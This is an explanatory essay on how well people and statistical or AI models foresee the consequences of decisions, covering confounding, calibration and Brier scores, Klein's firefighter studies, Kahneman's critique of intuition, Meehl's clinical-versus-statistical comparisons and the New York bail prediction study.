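# Human Foresight About the Consequences of Decisions, and What Machine Recommendations Can Add

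## What foreseeing a decision's consequences involves

People who make decisions have to guess what their choices will cause. A doctor picks a treatment expecting it to help, a town council pays for a programme expecting crime to fall, and both learn only afterwards whether they were right. Researchers in psychology, economics and forecasting have measured how good such guesses are, mostly by comparing predictions with what happened. They have also compared people's predictions with those of statistical models and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). People still disagree about whether decision-makers should rely on experience, a model, a mixture of the two or neither, partly because they use the word "forecast" for different things.

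### Event, conditional and causal forecasts

An event forecast is the probability that something will happen, with no decision specified, such as a 45% chance that crime rises in a given town next year. A conditional forecast is the probability that something will happen in cases where a stated condition holds, such as the chance that crime rises in towns that adopt a prevention programme. A causal forecast is an estimate of how much an action would change an outcome, compared with not taking it, such as how many percentage points the programme would add to or subtract from the chance that crime rises in the town.

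Conditional and causal forecasts sound alike but can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Crime is trending up in 100 towns, and 80 of them adopt a crime-reduction programme. Another 100 towns are calm, and 20 of them adopt the programme. It lowers the chance of a rise in crime by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 70% to 60% in the first and from 30% to 20% in the second.

| Towns | Number | Chance of a crime rise | Expected number of rises |
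|---|---|---|---|
| Trending up, with programme | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| Calm, with programme | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Trending up, without programme | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Calm, without programme | 80 | 30% | 24 |

Crime rises in 52 of the 100 adopting towns and in 38 of the 100 others. An insurer who knows only that a town has adopted the programme is right to put its risk of rising crime at 52%. But a mayor would be wrong to conclude that the programme raises the risk by 14 points, because it lowers the risk by 10. The towns that adopted it were mostly already in trouble. Statisticians call this confounding. The earlier trend influences both the choice and the outcome, so the two are correlated for reasons other than the choice's effect.

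Economists have met the same problem in real crime figures. Earlier studies had found little evidence that police reduce crime, but Levitt (1995), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring*, pointed out that cities also spend more on police when crime is high. Levitt therefore studied increases in police that had another cause, using the disproportionate hiring by large US cities in election years. He estimated that each additional officer prevented eight to ten serious crimes. Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, argued instead that errors in counting police officers may have distorted the earlier estimates more than confounding did. After correcting for these errors, they still found that 10% more officers reduced crime by roughly 5%, weighted by the cost of each crime.

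Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities, can have the same problem. In a conditional bet, stakes are returned if the condition isn't met. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight discusses a 2022 market that put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. Perhaps traders thought a no-fly zone would lead to air clashes and escalation. But the prices would also make sense if the zone itself were harmless but declaring it showed that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to do other dangerous things.

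A decision-maker needs the causal forecast because the choice is between a future with the action and one without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard notation for this. Y(1) is the outcome if the decision-maker acts, Y(0) is the outcome if not, and the average effect is the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0). Crime would rise in 40% of the 200 towns if all of them adopted the programme and in 50% if none did, so the average effect is the 10-point cut. No single town ever shows both outcomes, so somebody has to infer the missing one.

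The obvious way is to compare towns of the same type, 60% against 70% among the troubled towns and 20% against 30% among the calm ones. This gives the right answer here, but only under assumptions that Liu and colleagues spell out. Towns of each type must include both adopters and non-adopters. One town's programme must not affect crime in another, as it would if burglars moved to the next town. And no other difference between the towns, such as an energetic new police chief, may influence both whether a town adopts the programme and how much crime it has. The data cannot confirm that last assumption, which is why Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, argue that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of causal estimates from observational data alone.

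Adjusting for more variables does not always help either. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. Smoking lowers birth weight, so adjusting for birth weight can make smoking look protective. The analyst has to know enough about pregnancy to leave birth weight out.

Chance removes most of the difficulty. If a coin toss decided which towns adopted the programme, about half of each group would do so, crime would rise in 40% of adopting towns and 50% of the rest, and the conditional and causal answers would agree. Dynomight suggests that decision-makers who use markets could commit to this occasionally: roll a 20-sided die, cancel all bets on 1 to 19 and decide freely, and on a 20 let a coin decide and the bets stand. (Dynomight would still prefer that NATO not settle no-fly zones this way.)

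An event forecast is enough for some decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and everybody knows what it does in a shower. The choice still depends on this causal knowledge, which is usually missing for a crime programme or a new drug.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

A recommendation is advice to take a particular option, based on forecasts and a view of what the outcomes are worth. Suppose the programme costs 5 units and a rise in crime would cost the town 100. Cutting the risk by 10 percentage points is then worth 0.10 × 100 = 10 units, more than the programme costs, so an adviser would recommend adopting it. If a rise in crime would cost only 40, the same cut is worth 4 units, and the adviser would recommend against it. Two advisers can therefore agree on every probability and still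 make opposite recommendations. A council may reject a recommendation because it disputes the forecast, or because it accepts the forecast but cares about something else. If the adviser gives only the conclusion, the council can't tell whether it disagrees with the forecast or with the values behind the advice.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed building a government around this division. In Hanson (2013), *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, voters would choose the goals and speculators would bet on which policies would achieve them. This scheme, known as futarchy, has the same problem as the no-fly-zone market. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* points out that a 90% chance of A given B, which holds for someone who observes B, may not hold for someone who brings B about.

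The causal forecast does not have to be exact. With a crime rise costing 100, any cut larger than 5 points justifies the programme, so an adviser who estimates 8 points and one who estimates 25 will both recommend it. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) makes the general point that a good choice depends on ranking the options correctly, which is possible even with a poor estimate of an effect. An error in the sign, like the mayor's, is more serious because it can lead to the wrong choice.

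Institutions also often give help to whoever faces the highest risk, which is a different rule from giving it where it will do the most good. In the example, the programme lowers the risk by 10 points in calm and troubled towns alike, so even an excellent forecast of where crime will rise can't be used to work out where the money would achieve more. A council might still favour the troubled towns because they are in greater need. Liu and colleagues accept that reason as legitimate but want institutions to state it openly.

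In medicine, the mix-up can kill patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the model still looks as accurate as before.

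### Calibration and the Brier score

To decide whether to trust a forecaster, people can check the calibration and Brier score of past forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80%, the event happens about 80% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

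Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance is 0.8, a forecaster who gives 0.8 can expect an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to certainty gives 0.20, and so does hedging down to 0.6. For a stated probability p and a true probability q, the expected score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, so even a perfect forecaster does not score 0 on uncertain events. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that a score of 0 more likely indicates a mistake. Scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable, because the best possible expected score is 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.25 for a coin toss.

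Good calibration is not the same as being informative. Crime rises in 90 of the 200 towns, so a forecaster who gives 45% for every one of them has perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.248, without telling any town from another. A forecaster who knows each town's trend and whether it adopted the programme, and gives the true chance in each case, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.217. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra behind the gap:

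Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability here measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Both town forecasters have a reliability term of zero, and the gap of about 0.03 between their scores comes entirely from resolution.

A forecaster who knows only which towns adopted the programme, and gives 52% for those and 38% for the rest, is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.243, slightly better than the one who gives 45% everywhere. The mayor could mistake the gap between those two numbers for the programme's effect, and neither calibration nor the score would reveal the error. A good record on event or conditional forecasts is therefore weak evidence of skill at causal forecasts, which need to be tested separately, ideally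 against randomised trials. Good calibration can even be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if a model used to allocate treatment is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has changed nothing, because the old probabilities would no longer fit if the new treatment choices had altered anyone's outcome.

Many recent results for AI use a rescaled version of the score. The formula in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so that higher is better, perfect foresight gets 100% and constant answers of 50% get 50%. The institute calls this the Brier Index and uses it for ForecastBench, its running test of AI and human forecasters on future events. A perfectly honest forecaster of events that each have an 80% chance would get only 60% on it. (Forecasts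 of quantities, such as next year's number of burglaries, call for scores that cover a whole range of outcomes.)

### Irreducible error and unfamiliar cases

Irreducible error is the forecasting error that remains however good the forecaster and the available data are. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed families from a long-running US study after researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at 15 from data collected up to age nine. The best model predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. That term he had been attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games, which no survey of a nine-year-old could have recorded. By their definition, a better algorithm cannot reduce this error, but changing the task can, for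 example by using different data or predicting a different outcome. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, reply that "irreducible" always means irreducible with the information at hand, and that nobody can know where the final limit lies. They can both be right, but a council that must vote this month has to rely on the information at hand.

Out-of-distribution cases differ systematically from the ones a person or model learned from. Decisions regularly produce them, since the point of acting is often to try something new. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested forecasting models on simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. The models saw a history of interventions and had to predict the effect of one more. When the new intervention repeated an earlier one, the models improved on a naive forecast, which repeats the last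 value, by 48% to 85%. When it went beyond the range in the history, the improvement fell to between −7% and 50%, so at least one model did worse than the naive forecast. Reforms can cause the same problem in courts. Liu and colleagues cite a warning about "zombie predictions", in which a risk model trained on records from before a bail reform continues to overestimate the danger that defendants pose.

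### Four views on whose judgement to rely on

Some people think experienced practitioners foresee consequences well enough, because long practice has taught them what decisions tend to cause. Others think formulas and statistical models, now including AI, are better than people's case-by-case judgement and should replace it wherever possible. Sceptics of both views hold that nobody can predict a decision's consequences beyond a certain point, so it is wiser to prepare for surprises than to look for a better forecaster. A fourth group thinks people should make the decisions with advice from machines, because each catches mistakes the other would make.

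These views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer, including whether AI forecasts events as well as the best people do and whether any such skill carries over to causal forecasts. Early evidence on causal forecasts is mixed. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, while Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that AI forecasts of treatment effects beat simple benchmarks. The views also differ on whether forecasts hold up in conditions unlike the past, and on what to do when studies, experts and models conflict. The case for people keeping the final say depends heavily on whether they can tell good machine advice from bad.

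## The view that experienced practitioners foresee well enough

The psychologist Gary Klein has argued for decades that people who have done a job for years usually have a good idea of what their decisions will lead to. Klein helped found naturalistic decision making (NDM), the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure and uncertainty. Most earlier researchers had given volunteers options in a laboratory and checked their choices against the rules of probability, which the volunteers often broke. Klein (2008) writes in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that this research had shown how people *don't* decide, and that the training and software meant to correct such errors did not improve decisions in the field.

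The new approach gained support after 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. The Navy then began paying for research on decisions under stress. In 1989 about 30 researchers who studied firefighters, nuclear plant operators, officers and other practitioners met to compare their findings. They had worked separately but reached similar conclusions. Experienced people used the past to work out quickly what kind of situation they were in, and from that they knew roughly what to do.

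### The fireground interviews

Klein's own evidence began with firefighters. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers with 12 to 37 years of experience. The officers described 32 challenging or unusual incidents, nearly all of them fires. Each officer first told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had known at each point, what else he could have done and how he had decided what to do.

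The researchers identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. They had expected officers to save time by comparing just two options, and had thought this a radical idea, but officers usually didn't compare options at all. At 127 of the points (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what one normally does in it. Officers compared options at only 18 points and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. Officers made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and many didn't feel that they had been making decisions at all.

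But one fire in effect turned officers with long experience of ordinary fires into novices. In midwinter an oil tank ruptured and ignited at a pumping station, with flames more than 50 feet high, and none of the local crews had ever seen anything like it. They argued for two days and spent a third just planning. "Our heads were like stone," one commander recalled. They needed a week and the help of outside consultants to contain the fire.

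### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues turned these findings into the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, the decision-maker first judges whether the situation is familiar, and looks for more information if it isn't. If it is familiar, the decision-maker also recognizes which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what to expect next, and what action people typically take.

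The expectations matter because, when one turns out wrong, the decision-maker can tell that he has misread the situation. In one incident, a captain and his crew sprayed water on what looked like the source of a house fire. The flames should have died down and the room cooled, but it stayed very hot and strangely quiet. The captain did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within about a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the combination of heat, sound and the fire's response to water did not match a normal fire.

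If events match expectations, the decision-maker imagines carrying out the most typical action in the present circumstances, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, they go ahead with it. If it nearly works, they modify it, and if it fails, they consider the next most typical action. They choose the first action that seems good enough, without scoring the options side by side. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by Klein's company, ShadowBox Training, experts don't always run the simulation, but they often do so to make sure they haven't forgotten anything.

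A mental simulation is a small causal forecast of what will follow if a person takes a particular action. One winter night in 1985, a rescue lieutenant made several in under a minute. A woman had come off a highway overpass and was lying face down and semi-conscious across the metal bars that held up a road sign. Two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The lieutenant recognised the kind of job it was, and his immediate goal was to secure her before she slipped.

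The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which straps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew. Attaching it from behind would put a severe strain on her back, as tests the next day confirmed. He considered a Howd strap, another standard device, and rejected it for the same reasons. He thought of other ways to use the strap, but all of them were too complicated to explain to the crew. Then he remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It had a single buckle and could go on from behind, so he ordered it.

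The belt was far too big because it was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. When the woman began to slide off the bar, she slipped through it, and a ladder crew just below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists, which would have worked. In his simulations he had correctly ruled out two standard devices, but he had missed a simple flaw in the belt. He stopped at the first acceptable option, so he had no reason to keep looking for a better one.

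### The premortem

When there is more time, a team can look for such flaws deliberately, using Klein's premortem. The team describes its plan and then imagines that the project has ended in disaster. Everyone has two minutes to write down why it failed, and the facilitator then collects reasons from each person, starting with the leader. People tend to keep their doubts to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan, and the premortem makes voicing them part of the task.

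Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for documenting errors in human judgement, also backs the method. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) base the case for it on 1989 research suggesting that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. This is a reason to expect longer lists of problems, but it doesn't establish that teams end up with better plans, and Kahneman and Klein cite no trial in which they did. The method could also lead a team to abandon a good plan.

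### The objection from research on biases

Kahneman learned to distrust intuition as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each one and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he still felt that he understood the next candidate just as well. He named this feeling the illusion of validity.

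Training doesn't reliably fix the problem. Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments. The researchers chose badly when they relied on intuition, even though they knew how to calculate the answer.

Kahneman's explanation is that people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When asked to guess the university grades of Julie, a student who read fluently at the age of four, most people immediately think of high grades. They judge how remarkable her early reading was and convert that judgment into a grade. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average. This is a problem for Klein's view because the bad guess comes to mind as quickly and easily as a chess master's good move, and people can't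 tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a shortcut like this one.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years and were surprised to agree on most points. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. First, the environment must have stable relationships between cues people can notice and what happens next, including the results of actions they might take. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

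A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they played well, but better moves win more money over time, so players can learn them.

Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so several pieces of weak evidence that all point the same way can make someone very sure even when one or both conditions are missing. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it. The table applies this advice to four judgements they discuss and to the town council's crime programme from the previous section.

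| Judgement | Are there reliable cues? | Is there quick, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| A fire officer judging whether a building will collapse | Yes | Yes, usually during the same fire |
| A nurse judging whether a newborn has an infection | Yes | Yes, from blood tests and later symptoms |
| A trader judging whether a share will do well | Hardly any that the price doesn't already reflect | Prices arrive constantly but teach little |
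| An expert forecasting a country's politics many years ahead | Hardly any | Late, sparse and ambiguous |
| A council judging whether a programme will cut crime | Some | Late, and mixed up with everything else that affects crime |

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit are a particularly good case for Klein's side, because a laboratory test can show whether they were right. They could spot life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. NDM researchers questioned them about specific babies and drew up a list of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme for new staff.

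Skill can also vary a good deal within a profession. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those without it. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging whether customers' debts are sound and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such variation is normal. It is also a source of overconfidence, because someone who is rightly confident about one task can easily carry that confidence over to another.

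Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

The physician saw outcomes but learned nothing about what he was causing, which is a risk for anyone who makes causal forecasts. Firefighters can see the effects of their actions unusually easily. When water reaches the heart of a fire, the smoke turns whitish within 30 to 60 seconds, and if it doesn't, the officer knows the hose is pointing at the wrong place. A council that adopts a crime programme gets no such signal, even if crime falls the next year. A councillor could make such decisions for twenty years and still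 have very little skill at foreseeing their effects. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore need a stricter reading for causal forecasts, in which the feedback has to reflect the action itself rather than whatever else was happening at the time.

### What interviews after the event can establish

Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, and they say they did not study whether those decisions were correct. They offer their data as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. Later writing about expert intuition is often less careful about these limits.

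The officers described mistakes and bad outcomes as well as successes. Five of the 32 incidents included some disappointment about the outcome, one captain described misjudging how far a fire had climbed up a laundry chute, and three women died in a fire at a foster home for adults. But the accounts are still selected in a subtler way. In two of them, an officer left a burning building shortly before the floor gave way, and both men spoke of a sixth sense. An officer who has the same feeling but evacuates a building that turns out to be sound has little to tell a researcher. Without a count of needless evacuations, we cannot tell how often the sixth sense is right.

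Memory is another weak point. Eleven of the incidents had happened more than three years before the interview, and psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. To limit such errors, the interviewers asked officers what they had been seeing, hearing and thinking, and not only why they had acted. They also pressed first for signs that the officer had weighed options, and looked for other explanations only if they found none. The officers insisted that they had considered no other options, so they were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

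The 81% figure is less reliable than it seems. Officers usually couldn't name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. A stricter definition of a real alternative would have produced fewer decision points, and a larger share of them would probably have involved comparison. The team also didn't formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way, because each incident took three to seven hours to code. Klein reports that other researchers have since replicated the general finding, with recognition typically accounting for 80% to 90% of decisions, but replications that use the same kind of interview may share the same weaknesses.

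Chess provides a better test, because researchers can assess the quality of a move without relying on anyone's memory. Klein and three colleagues found in 1995 that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than chance, as the model predicts, and another team later obtained similar results. But chess players have fixed rules and clear feedback from thousands of games. The results confirm that skilled intuition exists under very good conditions, so managers or ministers can't assume theirs is as good.

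### What NDM researchers say about AI

NDM researchers were sceptical of machine recommendations long before modern AI. In 1988 Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore decision aids that gave them options, or would perform worse when using them. They expected better results from aids that helped people understand the situation. An aid for the rescue lieutenant might have shown him what the ladder belt was made to fit and left the choice to him.

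Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, adds an argument known as Fredkin's paradox. If one option is clearly better than the others, people need no help choosing it, and if the options are nearly equal, the choice is hard but hardly matters. Advice on which option to take would therefore seldom be useful. The argument works only if people can see how good their options are. A doctor who is confidently wrong about a patient sees one clearly better option and feels no need for help, even though advice would be most valuable in that situation. Klein also notes that people rarely ask for decision aids, and he cites a study in which students were very satisfied with their own decisions. But he has agreed with Kahneman that such satisfaction is weak evidence that the decisions were good.

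He would rather spend the effort on building expertise. In his ShadowBox method, trainees work through a scenario, write down what they would do and why, and compare their answers with those of a group of experts.

More recently, Klein has addressed claims that AI outperforms experts. In a Psychology Today column, he lists five research communities that question the value of expertise. He considers the information technology community the most vigorous, because its members present systems such as ChatGPT as more competent in many cases than even skilled people. He thinks they overlook some of these people's key strengths, but he accepts that AI can usefully augment expertise.

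His most detailed criticism concerns a machine-learning model for heart problems in emergency departments. Garfield reproduces the argument in *Lucidea's Lens* without naming the study, but the description fits Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They found that doctors tested too many patients who were unlikely to be having a heart attack and too few who were likely to be. They checked this by comparing shifts when doctors tested more with shifts when they tested less, since patients don't normally choose their shift.

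Klein objects that the comparison was unfair. The model learned from what had happened to patients, while emergency doctors often never find out, because test results may arrive after their shift and nobody sends them a 30-day follow-up. This explains well why the doctors did worse, but it does little to defend their judgement, since Klein himself gives lack of feedback as one of two reasons to distrust intuition. A patient with chest pain still needs the more accurate answer, even if the doctors had less chance to learn.

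He also rejects the charge of bias, arguing that the doctors never saw the 16,405 variables available to the model and had to rely on generally useful rules of thumb. That answers the complaint that their picture of risk was too simple. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer also suggest that doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain, which the doctors did know about.

Klein's argument about the source of the model's data is stronger. He suspects that many entries in the health records were judgement calls by experienced staff, so the model was building on their expertise. If so, a hospital that replaced those staff with the model would gradually lose the information that made the model accurate. The comparison would support using the model alongside them, but would provide little evidence of how well it would do alone.

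Klein also points out that the model's accuracy levelled off at about 20 variables, few enough to teach to doctors. People who favour formulas could reply that 20 variables also fit on a checklist, which applies the same weights every time and isn't affected by fatigue. A hospital could test Klein's view fairly cheaply by sending its emergency doctors their patients' 30-day outcomes and seeing whether the doctors' accuracy moved closer to the model's.

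## The view that formulas and models judge better than people

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the case, perhaps after talking with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule or statistical model combines the facts, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing the two, depending on which ones count, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

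*Comparative Efficiency of Informal and Formal Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the earliest comparison, which dates from 1928. For each of some 3,000 offenders, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

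*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and four colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 such studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Most of the rest were near ties, where the formula is still preferable if it costs less than the expert. Grove and Meehl attributed the experts' few wins to chance and to extra information that the formulas didn't have.

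This record is strong, but it comes mostly from questions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or how well a student will do. Few of the studies tested forecasts of what a decision would cause.

### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

A formula based only on an expert's own opinions can beat the expert. For example, a judge estimating how likely defendants are to miss their court date might know that people who have missed court before are riskier, but give different answers to identical files on different days.

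| Defendant's record | True chance | Judge on Monday | Judge on Friday | Formula fitted to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed dates | 20% | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Two missed dates | 40% | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The formula starts at 25% and adds 5 points for each missed date, which reproduces the judge's average answers. If all four situations are equally common, the judge's expected Brier score is 0.219 and the formula's is 0.203. Someone who knew nothing about individual defendants and said 30% every time would score 0.210, so the judge's inconsistency adds more error than the judge's knowledge removes. The formula uses that knowledge without the inconsistency. Like the judge, it gives missed dates too little weight, adding 5 points for each when it should add 10. A formula fitted to what defendants did would correct that too, and score 0.200.

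In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated 29 clinicians who had to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using personality test profiles. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the correct diagnosis, where 1 would be perfect, and the formulas reached 0.31. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that even cruder formulas could do well. When the University of Oregon tried to predict how its faculty would later rate graduate students, the admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings. A formula imitating the committee reached 0.25, one using weights estimated from other students' results reached 0.38, and one giving every cue equal weight reached 0.48. Weights estimated from a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample, a problem that equal weights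 avoid. Somebody still has to know which cues matter and in which direction, so Dawes's result supports having experts choose the cues and a formula combine them.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. A company can detect such noise by giving several people the same file, even if it never learns the right price. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, so reducing either term by a given amount lowers the error equally.

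Experts may use cruder rules than they realise, even though people who defend their judgement often say that a formula is too crude for a complicated case. Judges setting bail say they consider many factors, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. The review also cites evidence that irrelevant details, such as an arbitrary number mentioned earlier, can sway judges. Such details don't affect a formula's result because nobody enters them.

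### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues (2018), is the fullest attempt to find out whether better predictions would lead to better decisions. One of the colleagues, Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the heart attack study that Klein criticised. They used records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Their model used the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age to predict how likely the defendant was to miss court after release. It was built with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before.

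In the simulations, using the model's ranking to choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime also fell. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

These simulations face a problem that researchers call selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with a lender. If a loan officer approved an application that an AI system would have refused, the repayment records show whose decision was right. If the officer refused an application that the AI would have approved, there are no repayment records to check. Nobody knows, either, whether the defendants jailed in New York would have turned up for court if released. It is risky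 to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for something that the records leave out.

Kleinberg and colleagues' remedy relies on some judges being much more lenient than others, even though chance largely determines who gets which case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar 100 releases 80, and 15 miss court. The researchers know how all of the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so they can let the model pick ten more to jail and count how many of the remaining 80 missed court. If seven of the model's ten missed court, its 80 releases include 11 people who did, compared with the stricter judge's 15.

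This comparison can only test decisions to jail more people. The headline figures also involve releasing people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and the researchers had to make assumptions about them. They repeated the simulations under different assumptions, including that these defendants were riskier than their records suggested. The large gains are therefore estimates that depend on assumptions, while the finding that strict judges make poor choices about whom else to jail has firmer support.

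The judges often released high-risk people charged with something minor and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the current charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next-riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues also fitted a model to the judges' decisions instead of to the defendants' behaviour, and it too did better than the judges at reducing crime, repeating Goldberg's result on a much larger scale.

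Predictions are unusually easy to turn into decisions about bail. A defendant in jail is very unlikely to miss a court date, so the judge mainly needs to know what the defendant would do if released. A council choosing a crime programme also needs to know what effect the programme would have.

### Later tests against judges

Later research supports a narrower claim. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm's decisions in place of the judges' where they made those mistakes improved the results. Whether the algorithm should make all the decisions depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

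Most courts use tools much simpler than the New York model, often scores built from a handful of facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. This means that, given one defendant who goes on to offend and one who doesn't, a tool scores the one who offends higher 64% to 73% of the time. More elaborate machine learning doesn't reliably improve on this, perhaps because a few facts about age and criminal history contain few complicated patterns.

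One widely discussed experiment suggested that such tools were no better than amateurs at predicting reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts that 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool. But the participants learned immediately whether each guess was right, which doesn't happen in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people did considerably worse in studies without that feedback.

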